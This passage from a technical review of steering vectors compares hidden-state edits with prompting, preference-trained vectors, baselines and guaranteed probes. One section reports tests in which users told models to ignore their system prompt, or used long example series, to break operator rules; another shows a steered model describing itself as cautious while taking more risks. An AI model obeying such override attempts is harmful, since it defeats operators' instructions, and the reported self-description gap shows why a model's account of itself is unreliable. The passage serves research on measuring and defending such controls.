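Of the successful repairs, 93 percent kept the steered behaviour, meaning that the model still gave the higher score to the same one of the two answer options as before. The test didn't involve reading the replies, so a reply could pass and still argue weakly, or even inconsistently, for that option. Multiplying 93 percent by the share of attempts that succeeded suggests that at most about 72 percent of attempts both restored the dimension and kept the preferred option. When the repair added formality to Qwen, only 61 percent of successful repairs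 kept the option.

People checked 484 of the successfully repaired replies for defects. They found 74 percent clean, 16 percent repetitive and 4 percent nonsensical.

### Combining vectors for several levels

A repair is a special case of steering towards two targets at once. Someone might also want a reply that is both formal and in the past tense, or both short and in German. The simplest approach is to add the vectors, but earlier results were mixed. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) recount that one team found that behaviours interfered when the behaviours' vectors were summed into one, while Stolfo and colleagues succeeded with two formatting instructions at different layers.

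Kang and colleagues added two vectors together, one to change the language of the output and one to make it brief, in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They added each vector at a layer where it worked well alone. In the smallest model, this was layer 6 for language and layer 14 for brevity. The combination worked for many languages but generally scored lower than asking for both changes in the prompt. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular overall but overlapped slightly at late layers, especially for languages whose text the model splits into more tokens.

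One reported success is a German reply about vaccines that includes "Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit". Both nouns are feminine, so German requires "keine". The edit produced a short reply in the right language, but the grammar is wrong. The score measures only language, length and relevance, so it doesn't account for such errors.

Ogasawara and colleagues tried to separate overlapping vectors by giving each its own coordinate. Steering against sycophancy and towards warmth by simple addition reduced warmth from 61.5 percent in the unsteered model to 30 percent. With separate coordinates, warmth was 42 to 43 percent and sycophancy was equally low. According to their equations, the method still adds the same two vectors and changes only the amount of each, so it can't remove a side effect that is part of the vector itself.

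Steering vectors can interfere with each other even when they are perpendicular, because later layers can mix them. Hewitt trained two vectors whose sum steers towards an unrelated task. A combination of vectors therefore needs its own test at every level it is meant to control.

### What a model reports and what it does

Steering can change how a model describes itself without changing what it does. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this with risk-taking in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured self-description with a general personality questionnaire and another about risky activities. They measured behaviour with two games in which the model decides how many cards to turn over or how many times to pump up a balloon. Each card or pump increases both the reward and the risk.

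They made vectors from several kinds of material and added them in the same way during the questionnaires and the games. They counted an effect only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors.

| Source of the vector | Effect on risk-taking | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers or personality types | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
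| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Typically no larger than for random vectors |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

Vectors made from descriptions changed what the models said about themselves but not how they played, even at greater strength. Vectors made from choices did the reverse, and only 7 percent of their effect carried over to the other game.

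Instructions seemed to affect both, but one instruction was "Flip as many cards as possible", and a vector made from such text might just promote large numbers. To test for shortcuts like this, Kocielnik and colleagues made twelve more vectors for features such as quantities, the wording of the task and the format of the answer. They projected these out of the steering vectors and measured the effect again. The vectors made from instructions kept only 32 percent of their effect on behaviour, and the remaining effect was indistinguishable from that of random vectors at every strength. The vectors made from choices kept 74 percent.

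The test may be too strict for the card game, where turning over more cards means taking more risk, so removing "more" could remove part of the real target. But the test still shows that the instructions had not produced a general willingness to take risks.

The team also combined a vector for behaviour with one for self-description. When both vectors pointed towards risk, or both away from it, the models' self-descriptions and choices moved together in 91 percent of cases. When they reversed the self-description vector, the models' self-descriptions and choices moved in opposite directions in 77 percent of cases. A steered model can therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

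All these results come from the probabilities of answers to single questions and cover only one trait, but they still matter for persona targets. If a model steered towards caution describes itself as careful, a separate test is still needed to check whether it also warns users about dangers.

### Whether the effect belongs to the vector

Even when an edit changes the intended property, the particular vector used may not be the cause. Almost any sufficiently large edit changes the output somehow, so researchers usually compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) argue that this test is too easy to pass.

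Vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore chose each vector's strength so that all of them changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts equally. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities before ($p$) and after ($q$) the edit:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

All the vectors had a divergence of about 0.1, the same as when a choice between two words shifts from 50:50 to 71:29.

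They then tested a difference-of-means vector meant to stop a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from agreeing with users' mistakes. The vector raised the desired answer's score relative to the other answer's by 4.23 points. Random vectors raised it by an average of 1.12 points, or 26.5 percent as much.

| Comparison vectors (320 of each) | 95 percent had an effect below | Number that beat the real vector |
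|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random, within the eight main axes of the hidden states | 3.84 | 0 |
| Same examples, with the sign of each difference chosen at random | 4.12 | 4 |

The real vector narrowly failed the test against the vectors in the bottom row. These use the same pairs of texts but randomly swap which text counts as having the target, and they often still retain the target. If the differences between paired texts all pointed the same way, any random swapping would give either the original direction or its exact opposite. A quarter of the swapped vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, and the four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

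The real vector's direction matters, since reversing it lowered the score by 3.90 points. But vectors with a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3 achieved 73 percent of its effect on average. Because many directions can produce most of the effect, it is hard to claim that this one is *the* direction for correcting users.

Luo and colleagues also tested steering with users who were right. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt from a user who has the fact wrong and one from a user who has it right. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways. In all four cases, steering made the model do better with mistaken users, but in three it also made the model do worse with users who were right. The vector seems to have made the model disagree more, whether or not the user was right.

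Three people then rated the models' written replies, and the results differed again. DeepSeek-V2-Lite stated the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often and did no worse with users who were right. Qwen, which had the only good result on the answer scores, improved by less than 2 points. An automatic judge was too inaccurate to resolve the difference, scoring 0.56 against the human ratings when the researchers had required 0.80.

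The disagreement is a reason for caution about the 93 percent result for discourse repairs and the questionnaire and game results, because they all rely on the scores of answer options.

### What to measure before claiming control at a level

Before claiming control at one level, a researcher has to rule out a change at another. This needs a test designed for the most likely alternative:

| Claimed target | What might have changed instead | Test |
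|---|---|---|
| Past tense | Words about the past, such as "ago" | Fix the event to describe, then check the verbs, the time words and the content separately |
| Formal register | Formal vocabulary | Replace the formal words with plain ones and see whether readers still find the text more formal |
| Warning | Alarmed wording | Use pairs of prompts with and without a danger, and count warnings in both |

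Evaluators should also score the same outputs for properties of words, grammar and discourse that the edit should leave unchanged. They should include length, topic and output language, since edits have changed all three by accident. The prompts must allow each side effect to appear. A set of factual questions, for instance, would hardly show that an edit has made a model less sympathetic. If a judge model scores the outputs, people should check its scores on steered text, because steering can produce kinds of text that the judge is rarely given.

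Random vectors that disturb the model as much as the steering vector does give a baseline for both the intended effect and the side effects. A vector for the suspected shortcut, such as one made only from pairs of formal and plain words, is a stricter comparison. If that vector works as well as the formality vector, there is no evidence that the formality vector controls anything beyond vocabulary.

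Finally, separate averages can hide how often an edit meets every condition in the same reply. Suppose that out of 100 replies, 80 become formal, 85 still answer the question and 75 keep their tense. Anywhere from 40 to 75 replies could meet all three conditions. Only a count of the replies that do shows how often the edit changed the chosen level and left the others alone.

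## Hidden-state edits compared with prompts and other methods

A hidden-state edit may not be the best method, even when it changes only its target. Asking for the property in the prompt requires no access to the model's internals and often works better. Other methods change word probabilities directly, or generate several candidate sentences and keep the ones that fit. The best choice depends on whether the target is a matter of words, grammar or discourse, and on who controls the prompt.

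### Prompts as the standard to beat

AxBench, the January 2025 benchmark that Wu and colleagues used to compare sources of steering vectors, also tested prompts and further training. For each of its 500 concepts, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 replies containing the concept, and the model under test wrote 72 ordinary replies. For the prompting method, another model wrote an instruction for each concept, which the researchers placed before the user's request. They tuned the steering methods by trying 14 strengths on five requests before the final test on five others, while the prompting method had no settings to tune.

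| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.89 |
| Learned edit to the prompt's hidden states at several layers (LoReFT) | 0.74 |
| Further training of the whole model (smaller model, 20 concepts only) | 0.68 |
| Further training of a small add-on to the weights (LoRA) | 0.62 |
| Vector trained to detect and steer at once (ReFT-r1) | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.17 |

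The advantage of prompts over steering vectors grew with model size. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, prompts scored about 0.7 and the best steering vector scored 0.63. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the best vector still scored 0.63, but prompts rose to 1.07, probably because larger models follow instructions better.

Autoencoders did worse than very simple baselines. A classifier that only counts words detected concepts with a score of 0.91, compared with 0.70 for autoencoder features, although the classifier may have benefited from characteristic wording in the machine-written examples. Bad labels explain much of the autoencoders' poor detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best detected the concept in the training examples, the detection score rose to 0.92. This did not improve steering, so better labels alone would probably not fix it.

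AxBench's concepts tend to involve single words, so prompts may have a smaller advantage on discourse targets. In SteerEval, prompts scored far higher than steering vectors on exact strings but about the same on broad intents. Bas and Novak also found the two methods about equal for personality traits.

### Training a vector on preferences

A difference of means is a crude way to make a vector, and part of its deficit disappears with training. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced RePS, the method behind the trained vectors in SteerEval. Each training example has a request, an ordinary reply $y$ and a reply $y_c$ that includes the concept. RePS adds the vector at a randomly chosen strength and computes how strongly the steered model prefers $y_c$:

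$$\Delta_{+} = \frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log p(y_c) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y)$$

Dividing by the lengths $|y_c|$ and $|y|$ keeps long replies from counting for more. The weight $\beta$ is at least 1 and grows when the unedited model finds $y_c$ much less likely than $y$. A second quantity, $\Delta_{-}$, does the reverse. It projects the vector out of the hidden states and measures how strongly the model then prefers the ordinary reply. Training adjusts the vector to minimise

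$$-\log \sigma(\Delta_{+}) - \log \sigma(\Delta_{-})$$

where $\sigma$ squashes a number to between 0 and 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the average log-probability per token is −2 for $y_c$ and −1 for $y$. Then $\Delta_{+}$ is −1 and the first term is 1.31. If training moves the averages to −0.5 and −2.5, $\Delta_{+}$ becomes 2 and the term falls to 0.13.

BiPO, an earlier preference method, measures these preferences relative to the unedited model, which tends to keep the steered model close to it. RePS drops this comparison because steering usually aims for replies the unedited model would rarely write, such as programming advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

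The scores below use AxBench's scale. The third column shows vectors trained simply to predict the replies that contain the concept.

| Model and layer | Difference of means | Trained by prediction | RePS | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.07 |
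| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | – | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | – | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.55 |

In the 9-billion-parameter model, RePS closed about three quarters of the gap between a difference-of-means vector and a prompt at layer 20, and about half at layer 31. Most of that gain came from training the vector rather than from the preference objective, which added at most 0.10. The Gemma 3 rows use different concepts and longer replies, so they aren't comparable with the rows above. In those rows, the vector still scored about 17 to 18 percent below the prompt.

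### Keeping a target out

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the same vectors can suppress a concept. They rewrote requests to call for the concept, then either subtracted the vector or told the model in its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to avoid the concept. The instruction worked better, scoring 1.26 out of 2 in the 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 1.03 for the RePS vector.

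The result reversed when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. This test used 20 checkable rules, like a requirement to include a telephone number.

| Method of suppression | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the user's message | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Instruction after the user's message | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| RePS vector, subtracted | 0.87 | 0.73 |

Attempts to persuade the model to ignore its instructions worked better on the larger model, perhaps because it also follows the user's instructions better. Another attack used a prompt containing a long series of example exchanges that broke the rule. Against this attack, the vector worked about as well as an instruction placed after the user's message and much better than one placed before it.

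Subtracting a vector is therefore the better choice when the operator wants to keep a property out of the text but the person writing the prompt wants it in. A more reliable way to keep out one exact string is to have the software that picks each token block any token that would complete it. This excludes the string completely, but not its synonyms.

### Whether a prompt could have done the same

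A prompt and a vector that both make a model formal generally produce different hidden states, so the vector isn't just a compressed prompt. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. "Non-surjective" means that prompts can't reach every possible hidden state, and they showed that steering almost always leads to one of the states that prompts can't reach.

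A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many possible prompts, and each produces one hidden state at a given layer and position. Prompts therefore reach only finitely many points in the continuous space of hidden states. Steering adds a vector $v$ to one of these points. The result matches another prompt's hidden state only if $v$ exactly equals the difference between the two states, and a randomly chosen vector has zero probability of equaling that difference.

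A difference of means comes from the model's own hidden states, so it isn't random. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the distance between a steered state and any given prompt's state as a function of the model's parameters. A smooth function of this kind is either zero for all parameter settings or zero only on a set of settings with probability zero. The paper rules out the first case by constructing a setting where the distance isn't zero. An earlier result extends the argument from randomly initialised models to trained ones.

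The theorem requires at least two texts on each side of the difference. With only one on each side, adding the vector to the second text's hidden state would give exactly the first text's hidden state. Someone could also choose a vector to force a match at one token, but the states would almost surely differ at the next token.

In tests on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, a search program recovered prompts from unsteered hidden states by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. When given steered states, it found no match even for the first token. The closest tokens usually reproduced the original prompt, which produced the unsteered reply.

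The theorem rules out only exact matches, so a prompt could still come very close to a steered state, and different states can produce the same text. It also applies to vectors too small to change a single word, so a state that no prompt can reach need not lead to unusual behaviour. The proof doesn't cover quantised models, which store rounded numbers, though a test on one gave similar results.

Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of a behaviour in the prompt. With enough examples, the model behaved more like a steered model, but its hidden states moved further from that model's. Any long prefix changes the hidden states, so distance is a rough measure, but the result suggests that prompts and steering vectors can produce similar behaviour by changing hidden states in different ways.

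Success with a steering vector doesn't prove that any prompt would work, or vice versa. Findings about side effects don't carry over either. A researcher who has shown that a formality vector doesn't change tense still has to check whether a prompt asking for formal text does.

### Words and style: changing probabilities directly

For word choice, one can skip the hidden states and change the scores of tokens just before the model picks one. *SWAI*, a method that An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, proposed, does this with word counts. It takes texts labelled by style and measures how typical each token is of the target style. Leaving out a smoothing step, the measure is

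$$z = \frac{\log\dfrac{a}{A-a} - \log\dfrac{b}{B-b}}{\sqrt{1/a + 1/b}}$$

where the token occurs $a$ times among the $A$ tokens of the target texts and $b$ times among the $B$ tokens of the others. If "purchase" occurs 30 times in 10,000 tokens of formal text and 5 times in 10,000 tokens of other text, $z$ is 3.7. With counts of 6 and 1 the ratio is the same, but $z$ is only 1.7 because the evidence is weaker.

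At each step, the method takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the scores of the 50 with the highest $z$. That makes each of them about 4.5 times as likely relative to the other 50. Words that make no sense in the context are rarely among the top 100, so the method rarely boosts them.

An and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge. When the model rewrote articles for one of three reading levels, the judge recognised the intended level 85 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for prompting. For politeness the figures were 77 and 57 percent, though the edited text had higher perplexity. Three human readers recognised the reading level 63 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the level. Shuffling the $z$ values among tokens lowered recognition of the reading level by 28 to 46 points, so the gain comes from boosting the right words.

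The comparison favors the method because the models had no training in following instructions, so prompting was bound to do badly. The comparison also includes no hidden-state edits. In principle, the method is close to adding a vector right before the output, and it has the same weakness with word senses. For a style that is mainly vocabulary, it is a sensible first choice when a prompt fails, since it needs only token scores, not a search over layers. An edit at an earlier layer makes more sense when the target is a word's meaning, as with AutoLexSteer's clue vectors, or facts about a person, as with REMEDI.

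### Sentence structure: sampling against a parse tree

A model that has begun a sentence with the wrong noun can't easily turn it into the required passive. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, avoid the problem by developing several sentences at once and dropping the ones that go wrong. The user supplies a parse tree with the words left blank, and the method tries to sample sentences $y$ in proportion to

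$$p(y)\,\varphi(t \mid y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the language model's probability for the sentence and $\varphi(t \mid y)$ is a parser's probability that the sentence has tree $t$. This can't be computed for every possible sentence, so after each word a tagger estimates how well each unfinished sentence fits the tree so far. When the sentences' weights become too uneven, the method draws a new set from the current ones in proportion to their weights.

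Xefteri and colleagues scored the results from 0 to 100 by how many phrases of the required syntax tree appear in the output's tree. Their method raised GPT-2-large's score from 12 to about 93 and Llama-3-8B's from 35 to about the same. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 47 when asked for the structure in a prompt and 53 when also shown five examples. Given the pattern of "There is always a chance", it wrote "There is clearly a big problem", which has an extra adjective. Current models may follow such instructions better.

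The method needs good candidate words. With the language model's own suggestions, GPT-2-large reached only 28. The high scores required a second, simple model that suggests words with the right part of speech, which made the sentences more repetitive. The user also has to know the complete tree, including the exact number of words, and some sentences reach that number before they are finished. In the tests, the model could write about anything, so the results don't show whether it could put a given event into a given structure.

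For whole sentence structures, this is still much stronger evidence of control than any hidden-state edit has produced. Changing tense doesn't require a full parse tree, and a plain request is the first thing to try because the present-tense vector also introduced unrelated content. Edits are better suited to a grammatical watermark, which needs certain constructions to be statistically detectable across the text without requiring a particular structure in any one sentence.

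### Whole responses: coarse control in diffusion models

Diffusion language models offer another way to control a whole response, because they start with every position masked and fill the text in over many steps. *ILRR*, by Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), steers them towards the general character of a reference text. At each step it masks the reference as heavily as the unfinished output, runs the model on both, and edits the output's hidden states:

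$$h_x' = h_x + \alpha(\bar h_y - \bar h_x)$$

The bars denote averages over about six neighbouring tokens in the reference $y$ and the output $x$. The edit is a steering vector that the method recomputes at every step and position. At the highest strength, it made all outputs of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, positive in sentiment. The best competing method, which samples several candidates and favours the promising ones, made 69 percent of outputs positive.

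In Avrahami and Nachmani's experiments, editing only the early steps worked better than editing only the late ones. This fits the idea that a diffusion model settles a text's broad character before its details. They tested only sentiment, toxicity and topic, so their results don't show whether editing late steps gives fine control over words or grammar. Their closest evidence on fine detail is that the model copied more of the reference's wording when the averaging window covered fewer tokens.

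The most interesting result for discourse is that when the reference text turned from positive to negative halfway through, only 47 percent of the outputs counted as positive. According to the paper, this happened because the shift carried over into the generated text. If so, a reference text could control the order of parts as well as the overall tone, which a constant vector can't do by itself. However, shuffling the reference text in ten-word pieces hardly affected sentiment, so the method doesn't depend on a coherent argument, and no one has tested whether it can transfer one.

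In ordinary models, the best argument for editing hidden states at this level is that it can adjust style by degrees, such as how stormy the *Typhoon* text is. A vector, unlike an instruction, has a strength that can be changed by small amounts.

### Why a trained model found discourse hardest

LingConv, the paraphrasing model that Elgaar and Amiri built in 2024, gives the opposite ranking of levels from the one in steering experiments. It takes 40 numerical targets, converts them to a vector, and adds the vector to the first input of the part of the network that writes the paraphrase. A second stage then repeatedly adjusts the source sentence's representation to bring a predictor's estimate of the 40 attributes closer to the targets. The table compares its errors with those of a paraphraser that has no such control:

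| Group of attributes | Error without control | Error with LingConv | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 12.73 | 3.51 | 72% |
| Syntactic | 8.82 | 2.31 | 74% |
| Discourse | 6.16 | 3.62 | 41% |

Elgaar and Amiri call discourse hardest because its error fell least. It also started lowest, and it ended about level with the lexical error.

The two rankings differ mainly because they concern different tasks. LingConv had to match exact numbers, which for discourse were often counts of names. In this test the numbers came from an unrelated sentence, so the model might have to paraphrase a sentence that mentions no places while including as many places as the unrelated one. A model steered to sound enthusiastic has many more ways to succeed and can write as many sentences as it needs, although exact counts are hard for steering too. LingConv's predictor was also much less accurate on discourse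 than on the other groups, so it was a poor guide for the second stage.

### A guarantee about hidden states

None of these comparisons promises that a property will stay out of a text. LiSeCo, which Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso presented in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (2024), comes with a mathematical guarantee. It trains a probe $w$ for an unwanted property, such as toxicity, and sets a limit $p$ on the probability the probe may give. While the model writes, LiSeCo leaves a hidden state alone if it is within the limit and otherwise makes the smallest change that brings it there. For a simple linear probe that change is

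$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h - c}{w \cdot w}\,w, \qquad c = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the worked example of "The dog", the probe for the past tense is $w$ = (2, 1, 0) and the limit is 27 percent, so $c$ is about −1. The hidden state (0, 1, 2) gives a reading of 73 percent. The edit moves the state to (−0.8, 0.6, 2), where the reading is exactly at the limit, and the probability of "barked" drops from 27 to 10 percent.

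The guarantee covers only the probe's reading at the edited layer. In the same model, a hidden state of (1, −3, 2) already satisfies the limit, so LiSeCo would leave it unchanged, and the model would write "barked" with a probability of 99 percent. In a real model, later layers can also restore the property. Setting a bound on the text itself would require estimating how often the property appears in generated replies.
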